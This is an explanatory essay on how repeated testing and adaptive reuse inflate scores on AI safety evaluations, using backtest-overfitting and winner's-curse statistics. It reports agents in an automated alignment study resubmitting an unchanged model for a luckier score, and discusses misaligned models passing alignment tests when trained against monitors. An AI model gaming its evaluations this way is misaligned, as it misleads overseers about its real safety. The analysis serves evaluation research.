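# How repeated testing on the same safety evaluations inflates apparent progress, and what quantitative finance can correct

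## Safety evaluations, repeated attempts and the comparison with backtests

A safety evaluation is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers use to measure an unwanted behaviour in an AI model. The model might deceive users, agree with their mistaken beliefs, or comply with a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round its refusals). Researchers who want to reduce the behaviour seldom find a good method at once, so they try a version, look at the score, change something and try again. They usually report the version that scored best.

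Repeated testing on the same safety evaluations makes progress look larger than it is. Part of the best version's lead is luck, and part comes from fitting the method to one particular test. Investment analysts have the same problem when they try thousands of trading strategies on the same price history, and quantitative finance has developed corrections for it. Whether those corrections help with safety scores depends on whether one wants to remove the inflation due to luck or the inflation due to fitting the test.

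### From a behaviour to a best score

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe the traditional routine. A person identifies a risk, defines how the model should behave, builds a dataset, trains the model further on it (finetuning), and repeats the process until the problem is gone. AI agents can now do most of this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked teams of agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten unwanted behaviours, and they describe the process in enough detail to follow step by step.

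For deception, the agents had to improve the results of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on three parts of MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model lies under pressure. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read the literature and a shared leaderboard, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, sent the result to a separate evaluator, saw the score and began again. This is hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a method in response to its score and keeping the changes that raise it. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports more than 150 attempts on deception in one run, the best of which closed 82% of the safety gap.

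"Closing the gap" needs a baseline, the score of the model before anyone changed it. Chen and colleagues computed, for each benchmark,

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

so that a model which starts at 0.40 and ends at 0.70 has closed half the gap. They then took the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. A method that fails to improve any one of them gets zero overall, which discourages the agents from specialising in the easiest.

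*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) makes a reasonable case for working this way. It argues that alignment research has suffered from a lack of agreed metrics, because newcomers don't know what to work on and nobody can tell whether a project is going well until the paper is out. But Marks also concedes that his team had only one good test environment for its auditing agents and so used it both to tune and to test them, which he calls "a massive no-no". Good tests take a lot of work to build, so researchers use them heavily. The model at the centre of this environment took 8 to 12 person-months to build.

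The usual safeguard is to divide evaluation items by how their results will be used. Developers use scores on the development set to guide changes to the method, then use the validation set to choose among finished versions. Results on a held-out evaluation play no part in designing or choosing the method. Zhang and colleagues split their generated test material into 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for a final check, which contained kinds of prompt that were absent from the training data. After 30 rounds of adjusting the training settings, they selected the rounds with the best trade-offs on the validation set and reported those rounds' results on the final 10%.

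Whether a benchmark is a clean test depends on how researchers use it, whatever they call it. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per behaviour hidden from the agents and called it held-out. To decide which method to carry forward to larger models and further audits, they took the leading methods on the leaderboard and picked the one with the highest held-out score. As they point out, this made the benchmark a validation set for that choice. The clean test was then Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents new scenarios and converses with the model under test, because they did not use its results to select anything. They also found that the top leaderboard method beat the baseline on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. This selection does not affect that finding, because the leaderboard ranking did not use the hidden scores.

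### How uncertain one score is

An item is one prompt, scenario or task. The scoring rule often gives it a 1 or a 0, and the evaluation's score is the average. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, complains that the field treats this average as an exact measurement when it is a noisy estimate of something else. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, says what the something else is. Suppose the items are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of items of the same kind. The quantity of interest is the average score over that whole population, and the score on the n items at hand estimates it. The standard error is the typical size of the miss. For yes-or-no items with an average score p,

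standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score will cover the population average about 95% of the time.

Safety evaluations are small enough for this to be a problem. The benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used have around 200 items on average. At a score of 50%, that gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 7 points each way. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that common jailbreak datasets have 100 to 500 prompts and that some published work used as few as 40. In its worked example, 75 successes in 150 prompts are compatible with a true rate from 41.7% to 58.3%.

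*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the two sources of noise in evaluation results. A language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, which is called prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since the evaluation could have used others that were equally good. The spread across five runs of the same evaluation shows only the prediction noise. If one model gets 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right and a rival gets 50, the first is not reliably better, even if each model repeats its own answers exactly on every run, because another hundred questions could easily reverse the order.

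Comparing a new version with its baseline on the same items makes real differences much easier to detect. Hard items tend to be hard for both, so the item-by-item differences vary less than the two scores do separately. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable if one compares only their averages. Pairing the results by question and averaging over repeated answers reduces that to between 2 and 4 points.

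When reported standard errors are wrong, they are usually too small. Test items that share a passage or are translations of one another carry less information than the same number of independent items, and Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. Messing (2026), as cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If so, the true standard errors are roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones, and any correction for repeated testing that starts from the reported figure will be too lenient.

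Even very large tests can fail to separate models with similar scores. Chandrahas reanalysed nine well-known models on a knowledge test of 14,042 questions and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons. Chandrahas had only the overall scores and so had to use an unpaired significance test, which is weaker than a paired one. With item-level data, a paired test might have separated some of those models.

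### What counts as an attempt

An attempt is any variant that someone scored, whether or not they reported it. Variants can differ in their training data or their hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Even the same recipe produces a slightly different model, with a slightly different score, when it is run with a new random seed (the number that fixes the order of the data and other chance elements of training). Stopping at a different checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, has the same effect. If a developer scores several seeds or checkpoints and keeps the best, each one counts as an attempt.

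A developer can also leave the model unchanged and alter the measurement by rewording the prompt, swapping the grader model (the AI model that judges free-form answers), scoring a subset of the items, or deciding afterwards which benchmark to feature. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated jailbreak attack against one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied only details such as the template that formats the conversation and the numerical precision of the weights. Among the setups that kept the system prompt, all of them reasonable, the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. A developer who tried several such setups and reported only the lowest rate could claim a sizeable safety gain without changing the model.

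Attempts multiply quickly. Someone who trains one model, saves five checkpoints, scores each with two graders on three benchmarks and reports the best score has made thirty attempts. Because the thirty scores are closely related, they offer far fewer than thirty independent chances of a lucky result.

The clearest example of repeated testing is scoring the same model more than once. When Chen and colleagues checked 1,601 of their agents' attempts for cheating, they confirmed 39 cases. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard, though none became a method the study reported. A person who trains a model with ten random seeds and publishes the best result is relying on luck in much the same way,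 usually with no intention to deceive.

Honest searching also inflates results. Chen and colleagues compared their agents' best method with proposals from 28 experienced researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. They caution that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and therefore "biased upwards".

### The analyst's version of the problem

A backtest is a simulation of how a trading strategy would have performed on past data. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives the simple example of a rule that holds a stock whenever its average price over the last m days is above its average over some longer period of n days. A computer can try every plausible pair of m and n on ten years of prices in moments, and some pair will have done best.

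The "best" strategy is usually the one with the highest Sharpe ratio, which is its average excess return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Excess return is the return above that of a safe asset, such as a government note. A strategy that beats the safe asset by 5% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

Like a safety score, a Sharpe ratio from a backtest is an estimate with a standard error. For a strategy with no skill, the standard error of the annual ratio is about 1/√y, where y is the number of years of data, so a longer price history reduces the error just as more items do in an evaluation. Bailey and colleagues calculate that if ten strategies with no skill are tested on one year of data, the best will show a Sharpe ratio of 1.57 on average, although its expected ratio on new data is zero. They add that analysts rarely disclose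 how many configurations they tried, so investors cannot judge the best one.

The correspondence runs as follows.

| Finance | Safety research |
|---|---|
| Price history used to design the strategy | Items in the development set |
| Trial: one configuration backtested | Attempt: one variant scored |
| Sharpe ratio | Score, or gain over the baseline |
| Out-of-sample data | Fresh items of the same kind |
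| Live trading | Deployment |

One important limit of the comparison with backtests is that markets produce new data every trading day, while a safety benchmark gets new items only if somebody writes them. Bailey and colleagues describe how two researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the next six months of prices, which did not yet exist when they fixed the strategy.

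Investors also eventually find out when a strategy was merely lucky, because they can compare its backtest with its actual returns. Safety researchers often have no equivalent check. A model that still deceives people in situations nobody tested may give no sign of it, and Anthropic notes that some failures are too rare or too recent to have a benchmark. Inflated safety scores are therefore harder to catch, which makes whatever one can calculate beforehand more important.

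### Four parts of a reported gain

One can write the gain that a developer reports for the best attempt as a sum:

reported gain = true improvement + luck in selection + fit to the items + transfer gap

**True improvement** is the reduction in the unwanted behaviour in the situations that matter, which for most methods means deployment.

**Luck in selection**, or selection inflation, is the part of the best attempt's score that is due to chance and would disappear on new test items of the same kind. It arises even if the developer wrote down every variant before seeing any scores, and it tends to grow with the number of attempts. Rerunning the best attempt on the same items removes the luck due to random variation in its answers, but luck from the choice of items remains until the items change.

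**Fit to the items** arises when a developer uses the results of earlier attempts to design the next one (adaptive reuse), which gradually tailors the method to the quirks of those items. This fit also disappears on fresh items.

**The transfer gap** is the difference between the gain on fresh items of the same kind and the gain in the situations that matter. A model may learn to resist every kind of jailbreak in a benchmark and still be vulnerable to the kinds its users invent. Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment on the essay by Marks, says his largest concern about auditing test beds is that they may resemble the dangerous cases too little for hill-climbing on them to be of much use. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a possible example in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. When they applied one of their agents' best training methods to a production system, the gain was half a point, which was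 within the noise, though they suspect their own adaptation of the method was at fault.

In a hypothetical example, a developer reports that a method cut deceptive answers by 24 percentage points on a 200-item evaluation. On 2,000 new items of the same kind, the cut is 15 points, and in deployment, if anyone could measure it, it would be 10. The true improvement is therefore 10 points and the transfer gap is 5. The remaining 9 points are luck and fit combined, and results on the new items alone are not enough to separate the two.

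The finance tools were built mainly to correct for luck. *Backtest overfitting and the post-hoc probability fallacy* (*Mathematical Investor*, 2022) calls backtest overfitting "a form of selection bias under multiple testing". Analysts also fit their strategies to the data. Bailey and colleagues describe a researcher who adds rules to remove trades she knows lost money. But their calculation of the expected best Sharpe ratio assumes that the trials are independent and that none of the strategies has any skill. It has no term for what the researcher learned between trials or for a market that stops resembling its past.

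## How choosing the best of many attempts inflates a score

Of the four parts of a reported gain, luck in selection is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a developer writes down a list of variants before seeing any scores, tests all of them on the same items and reports the best. For each variant,

measured gain = true gain + noise

Noise is as likely to raise a variant's measured gain as to lower it, so each measured gain is right on average. But the highest one is too high on average, because the top variant was usually lucky as well as good.

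Choosing the better of even two variants inflates the measured gain. If neither variant has any effect, and each measured gain has a standard error of 2 points, the higher gain will average 1.1 points above zero. The lower gain will average 1.1 points below zero, so the two errors would cancel out on average if the developer kept both results, but the developer discards the lower one.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who overestimated the prize the most. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, describes several ways to measure it. One is the gap between the winner's measured result and the true value of the best option on offer. Someone about to deploy the winner needs to know the selection inflation instead, which is the gap between the winner's measured result and the winner's own true value.

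### The best of 100 useless variants

A hypothetical example shows how large the inflation can be. A developer tests 100 variants of a safety method on 400 yes-or-no items and compares each variant with the unmodified model on the same items. Each variant's result differs from the unmodified model's on 20% of the items. The best variant scores 7 percentage points higher than the unmodified model.

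Only the disagreements affect the gain. An item counts +1 if the variant passes it and the baseline fails, −1 if the reverse happens, and 0 otherwise. When a variant has no true effect, +1 and −1 are equally likely, and the variance per item is simply the disagreement rate, 0.2. The standard error of the gain is therefore

√(0.2 / 400) = 0.0224, or 2.24 points

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the general version, which subtracts the square of the true gain from the disagreement rate. The subtraction makes almost no difference for gains of a few points.

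The next step is to work out how far the luckiest of N useless variants will rise above zero. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the variants are independent, this is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, multiplied by the standard error. Bailey and colleagues use this approximation for the expected maximum:

(1 − g) · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + g · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))

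Here g is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, 0.5772, and e is 2.718. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. For 100 variants the formula gives 0.4228 × 2.33 + 0.5772 × 2.68 = 2.53 standard errors. One standard error is 2.24 points, so this is 5.7 points.

| Independent variants, none with any effect | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Expected best gain, in points |
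|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 7.3 |

The inflation grows fastest over the first few attempts. Ten variants produce almost half as much as a thousand, so a developer can get a misleading result without an enormous search. The approximation is slightly high for small numbers (the exact figure for ten draws is 1.54) but close enough for this purpose. A simpler formula, √(2 ln N), gives only an upper bound, which is loose when N is small. Hu and Tang point out that it gives 1.67 for four attempts, when the true value is about 1.03.

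The developer's 7-point gain would be more than three standard errors above zero if it came from a single planned test, but as the best of 100 variants it is only 1.3 points above the 5.7 points that luck alone would produce on average. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) develops this comparison into a formal correction. The 5.7-point figure assumes that the variants are independent, and luck would usually produce a smaller gain among 100 closely related ones.

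### Estimating the winner's true gain

Suppose the true gains of the 100 variants differ, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, since assuming that none works would be too harsh. Some help a little, some do harm, and a 5-point improvement is rare.

Measured gains then vary for two reasons. Real differences contribute a variance of 2² = 4, and noise contributes 2.24² = 5. Only four ninths of the variance in the measured gains is real, so the best estimate of a variant's true gain is four ninths of its measured gain:

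7 × 4 / (4 + 5) ≈ 3.1 points

Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. The estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the true gain is probably between 0.2 and 6 points. The winning variant very likely does some good, but probably less than half the measured gain.

The developer can estimate the standard deviation of 2 points from the measured gains. If the 100 measured gains have a standard deviation of 3 points, their variance is 9, and subtracting the noise variance of 5 leaves 4 for the real differences, which is a standard deviation of 2 points. Hu and Tang tested a version of this method by having Qwen models (a family of open language models) repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. Each round produced four rewrites, which they scored both on the items used for selection and on a large held-out set. With 16 selection items,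 the best rewrite's advantage over its round's average was only 1 to 51% as large on the held-out set as on the selection items, depending on the setting. The winners' advantages were about 5 points too high on average without shrinkage, and shrinkage reduced the average error to at most 0.6 points.

That result is good on average, but the shrinkage factor from any single run was imprecise. The method also shrinks the winner's score too little when a few true effects are extreme, as they were when a rewrite broke the task altogether.

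Assuming an average true gain of zero may also be optimistic. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a crude one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace, and the average effect was negative in every setting. If the average true gain in the example were −2 points instead of zero, the best estimate of the 7-point winner's true gain would fall from 3.1 to 2.0 points.

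The shrinkage formula correctly leaves out the number of attempts. If the developer actually knows how true gains are distributed, the formula already accounts for how rare a real 7-point gain is, so a variant that scores 7 deserves the same estimate whether it was tested alone or with 99 others. The number of attempts does change how high the best score is likely to be. With true gains that have a standard deviation of 2 points, the averages are as follows.

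| Independent variants | Best measured gain | True gain of that variant | Selection inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.8 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

So a longer search does find better variants, but the measured gain rises more than twice as fast as the true one. Noise also often keeps the developer from picking the best variant. On average, the best of the 100 has a true gain of about 5.1 points, while the one the developer picks has 3.4.

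### Why more items and larger differences help

Quadrupling the number of items halves the standard error, which also halves the gain expected from luck when choosing the best of many useless variants. With 1,600 items instead of 400, the best of 100 useless variants would show a gain of 2.8 points rather than 5.7. Cutting this to 2 points would take about 3,200 items, far more than most safety evaluations have. For backtests, Bailey and colleagues calculate that someone with five years of prices should try no more than 45 independent configurations, because beyond that the best one can be expected to show an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 even if none has any skill.

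In Hu and Tang's experiments, adding items reduced the overstatement on average. The relevant figures come from the first round of each run, when the selection items had not yet influenced any decision. The rewrites accepted in that round looked better than they were by an average of 9.1 points with 16 items, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. Their model of selection under noise had implied 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. The close match holds only for the averages. In one setting with 16 items, the overstatement was 1.9 points where the model implied 5.9, and in another it was 12.9 where the model implied 7.0.

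Larger true differences between variants also reduce the inflation, because luck then has less effect on which one wins. If the true gains in the example had a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 2, the inflation for the best of 100 would fall from 4.2 points to 2.3. Adding items helps in a second way. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) separates the winner's total score into the score that the truly best option would earn on average and a premium from chance. A weaker variant's expected deficit grows in proportion to the number of items, while the luck that could make up the deficit grows only with the square root. With enough items, only variants close to the best still have a realistic chance of winning by luck.

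Both effects are visible on public leaderboards, where many developers' models compete on one set of tasks. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly redrew the tasks in 14 benchmarks and ranked the models again to estimate how much each top score was inflated. Their estimates range from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest come from tests with only 50 tasks.

Two of the other benchmarks are useful to compare because both have 114 tasks and seven models. They test how well AI agents handle customer service for a retailer and for a telephone company. The estimated inflation is 2.2 points on the retail test, where five models are too close to separate, and 0.2 points on the telephone test, where one model is clearly ahead. Part of this difference arises because the leader on the telephone test scores 98%, and scores so near the maximum have little room for noise.

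Inflation of a point or less can matter when progress comes in small steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, Xu and colleagues estimate that the leaders' score of 79.2% in early 2026 was 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. To check their method, they picked the leader on each benchmark using half of the tasks and scored it again on the other half. The two scores differed by 2.4 points on average, and subtracting the estimated inflation reduced the difference to 0.7 points.

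Prompt tuning gives figures of a similar size. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open models on maths and law questions, fixed a shortlist for each model and then scored every shortlisted prompt on a separate set of items. The top prompt scored on average 1 to 3 points above a reference value that gives nearly equal weight to every prompt on the shortlist. Not all of that gap is luck, because the top prompt may really be better than the rest. They also chose a prompt on a random half of the items and scored it on the other half. Averaged over ten such splits, the score was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the top prompt's original score. That difference is probably a better measure of the luck.

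### Stopping at the first pass

A developer can set a pass mark in advance, test variants one at a time and stop at the first that passes, instead of choosing the highest score. Suppose the pass mark in the example is a gain of 5 points and true gains again have a standard deviation of 2. About one variant in 21 will pass. Those variants will average a measured gain of 6.2 points and a true gain of 2.8, whether the developer rejected two variants beforehand or two hundred. The number of rejections doesn't affect these averages because each variant only has to clear a fixed mark. When the developer chooses the highest score, a variant has to beat all the others, so the winner tends to need more luck as variants are added.

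A pass mark does not remove the inflation, as the 3.4-point gap between those two averages shows, and it can even let through harmful changes. Hu and Tang consider a change that truly lowers performance by one standard error, under a rule that accepts any change with a positive measured gain. The rule usually rejects this change. When the rule accepts it, noise has raised the measured result by about 1.5 standard errors on average, so the harmful change looks like a modest improvement.

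*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* restates an argument by Matt MacDermott that applies the same reasoning to whole AI models. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) In his example, a developer has a list of training ideas, only 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that really has the aims its developers intended. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it. If the model fails, the developer discards it and tries another idea.

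Out of 1,000 models trained this way, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, however many independently trained models the developer rejected before it.

MacDermott contrasts this with penalizing a model during training for failing the test. If a small change to a misaligned model's weights would get it past the test, training will probably find that change. The test then filters out nothing, so the probability of alignment stays at about 10%. On this view, using a test to reject finished models is much safer than training against it.

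The arithmetic is correct, but how reassuring it is depends on how many ideas produce aligned models and how much more likely those models are to pass. If only 1% of ideas produced an aligned model, and aligned models were only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass would raise the odds of alignment from 1:99 to 2:99. That is a probability of about 2%, so a developer who followed the procedure perfectly would still end up with a misaligned model almost every time.

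A more basic difficulty is that the ideas are unlikely to be independent. *When is it Better to Train on the Alignment Proxy?*, a published reply to MacDermott, calls the independence assumption very unrealistic. The ideas come from one research community, whose members talk to each other and may share blind spots, and successive training runs often differ only in a few settings. So each failure is evidence that the remaining ideas are worse than the developer thought.

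In that case, the number of rejected models does matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 19% of the ideas work and a 50% chance that only 1% do, so the average is still 10%. If the first model passes, the probability that it is aligned is 50%, as before. If ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the probability that it is aligned is only about 25%, because ten failures make it much more likely that only 1% of the ideas work.

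The reply also disputes the advice to keep the test out of training. Its argument rests on Bayes' rule:

odds of alignment after a pass = (P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)) × odds of alignment before the test

Training on the test usually makes the fraction in brackets smaller, since more misaligned models learn to pass. But it could also raise the odds of alignment before the test, if the training pushes models towards good behaviour early on. The odds after the test are the product of the two. In MacDermott's example the fraction is 9 and the odds before the test are 1:9, which gives even odds, or a 50% chance of alignment. If training on the test made every model pass but raised the share of aligned models to 60%, the developer would be better off than with MacDermott's procedure. If the share rose only to 30%, the developer would be worse off. Nobody knows which case is closer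 to real alignment tests, so the reply shows that MacDermott's conclusion does not always hold, but it does not show that training on a test is wise.

Only 18% of the models in MacDermott's example pass, so the developer would have to train five or six on average to get one that does. That is practical when an attempt takes half an hour on one chip, but the reply notes that an organisation spending billions of dollars on each training run might be willing to discard only a few. It suggests using a good test on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas are bad, which is a better use of the information than drawing again at random from the same list. However, the 50% figure depends on the attempts being independent, and they no longer are once the developer uses earlier results to decide what to try next.

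## How learning from earlier scores fits a method to the test

Most developers choose each new variant based on earlier scores, rather than from a list written in advance. This adaptive reuse invalidates the calculations for a fixed list, because each new variant depends on the same test items that the developer will use to judge it.

For a variant chosen without reference to the items, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. The probability that its score on n items misses its population average by more than ε is at most

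2 · exp(−2ε²n)

With 400 items, the probability that a score misses by more than 10 points is at most 0.07%. If a developer fixes 100 variants in advance, the probability that any of their scores misses by that much is at most 100 times as large, or 7%. Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that this reasoning fails once the developer uses earlier scores to choose each variant.

Suppose the 400 items happen to include unusually many role-play jailbreaks. Variants that resist role-play score well, so the developer builds on them, and the next variants resist it even better. With a different draw, the developer would have built different variants. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to variants that would have been the same under any draw.

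The calculation has to multiply by the number of variants the developer could have built if the scores had come out differently, not just the number of attempts actually made. If each of 20 rounds can end in "keep" or "discard", there are about a million possible paths, and 0.07% times a million is far above 100%, so it sets no limit. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, therefore treat the dependence of new variants on earlier scores as a source of error separate from selection and repeated testing, both of which would inflate results even if every round used fresh items.

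### Random guesses that seem to detect deception

Blum and Hardt devised an attack that shows how large the inflation can get. Suppose an organisation tests deception detectors, which label transcripts of an AI model's conversations as deceptive or honest. It keeps the correct labels for 400 transcripts secret, but anyone can submit a list of 400 labels and learn what percentage are right. Someone with no detector at all can then do the following:

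1. Fill in 200 lists by tossing a coin for every transcript.
2. Submit all the lists and record their scores.
3. Throw away every list that scores 50% or less.
4. For each transcript, take the label that most of the remaining lists give it, and submit the result.

About 96 lists remain, with an average score of about 52%, so each has about a 52% chance of being right on any one test transcript. Because the lists make their mistakes independently, many of the mistakes cancel out in the vote, and the majority label is right about 66% of the time. On new transcripts, the remaining lists and their majority vote are still no better than guessing.

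| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote, same 400 transcripts | Majority vote, new transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 58% | 50% |
| 200 | 57% | 66% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 82% | 50% |

Reporting the best single list produces ordinary selection inflation, which barely grows between 50 and 1,000 attempts. The vote's advantage grows much faster because the vote uses information about the hidden labels gained from the scores. For k lists and n items, Blum and Hardt prove that the vote's advantage is at least proportional to √(k/n). The advantage of the best single list grows only with √(log k / n).

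They also ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The final vote scored far above chance on those 4,000, but its error rate on the other 8,000 stayed close to 50%. The attacker did not need to know which labels counted. Rounding scores to the nearest whole percentage point would not stop the attack, because the proof still works if each reported score is wrong by up to 1/√n, where n is the number of scored items. For 400 items, that is 5 percentage points.

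Only the last submission in this attack is adaptive, since the attacker could have written all the random lists in advance. One step of learning from the scores is therefore enough to fit a submission to the test.

Honest researchers can make the same mistake. An example from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues' *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) carries over easily to a deception detector. Suppose a researcher measures 100 features of a model's internal activity on 400 transcripts, and none of them is related to deception. By chance, each feature still has a slight correlation with deception, typically about 0.04, positive or negative. The researcher flips the sign of the features with negative correlations and adds all 100 together. The combined feature has a correlation of about 0.40 with deception on those transcripts and zero on new ones. The standard error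 would have been 0.05 if the researcher had fixed the combination in advance, so the correlation appears to be an overwhelming eight standard errors above zero.

A developer who tests ten small changes to a safety method separately, then merges the ones that raised the score, is also fitting the method to the test. Some of the changes may really help, but the merged method's score on the same items will also include the luck from every change that went into it.

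### The worst case in theory

Dwork and colleagues asked how many questions an analyst can answer accurately from a sample of n items if each question may be chosen after seeing the earlier answers. Scoring a variant of a method counts as one question. If the analyst fixes the questions in advance, the number grows exponentially with n. If the questions are adaptive and the answers are plain averages over the sample, it grows only in proportion to n. Arora and Zhang (2021) conclude in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that a test set could in principle become useless once the attempts outnumber the items. For a 200-item safety evaluation, that would take roughly 200 attempts, though these results give rates of growth without the constants.

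The organiser of a test can do better by adding random noise to each average before reporting it. Dwork and colleagues show that this allows about n² adaptive questions. They also describe a method that allows exponentially many, but it is far too slow to use on data with many attributes.

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves that no computationally efficient method can give valid answers to more than about n³ adaptive questions from n data points. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowers this limit to about n², so no efficient method can do much better than adding noise. Both proofs assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

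In Hardt and Ullman's proof, an analyst tries to discover which items are in the hidden sample. The analyst identifies one item with each round of about n² questions. When only a few items remain unidentified, the analyst can easily find a question for which the answer computed from the sample is badly wrong.

This analyst knows the whole population in advance and designs every question to expose the sample, whereas a researcher trying to make a model more honest does neither. The theory therefore shows that adaptive reuse can ruin a test, but not how much ordinary research damages one.

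### How the old benchmarks held up

Image recognition was a good field for checking whether methods had been fitted to their tests, because thousands of papers had reported results on the same few test sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two of the most popular benchmarks, CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has photographs in a thousand. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, collecting 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then tested a decade's worth of models on them.

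Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Although the drops are large, their pattern does not fit severe overfitting. If overfitting were the cause, later models should have lost the most, because they came after more years of tuning on the same test. But on CIFAR-10 the best model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older type of model fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test was associated with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

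Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, differing only in how readily human workers agreed that a photograph matched its label. Average accuracy on these versions ranged from 11.8 points below accuracy on the original test to 2.1 points above it.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later explained why even the most closely matched version was harder. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new photographs on the share of workers who accepted the label, but they estimated that share from only about ten workers per photograph. Many of the new candidates were poor photographs, so a high measured share was often due to luck. The winner's curse had thus affected the construction of the test too. When Engstrom and colleagues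 asked 40 workers about each photograph, the average share was 85.2% for the old ones and 80.7% for the new. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

These results may still include some fitting to the old tests. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have detected an effect that lowered every model's score by the same amount. Scores near 100% also have little room to rise on the easier test, which would make later progress look larger on the harder one.

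Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner comparison. It splits each test set in two, usually at random. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the competition and on the private part only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Of the competitions scored by accuracy, the one with the most submissions had more than 35,000. Among the top tenth of submissions, where fitting should be worst, the overfitting effect was typically below one point of accuracy.

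One speech-recognition competition received 24,263 submissions for only 3,171 public items, or almost eight submissions per item. At that ratio, the random-voting attack would greatly inflate public scores. Yet the top submissions did slightly better on the private items than on the public ones.

The four largest accuracy competitions still showed signs of mild fitting. Gaps too large for a random split to explain were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions. One would expect this order if competitors were learning from the public scores, although the calculation treated related submissions as independent.

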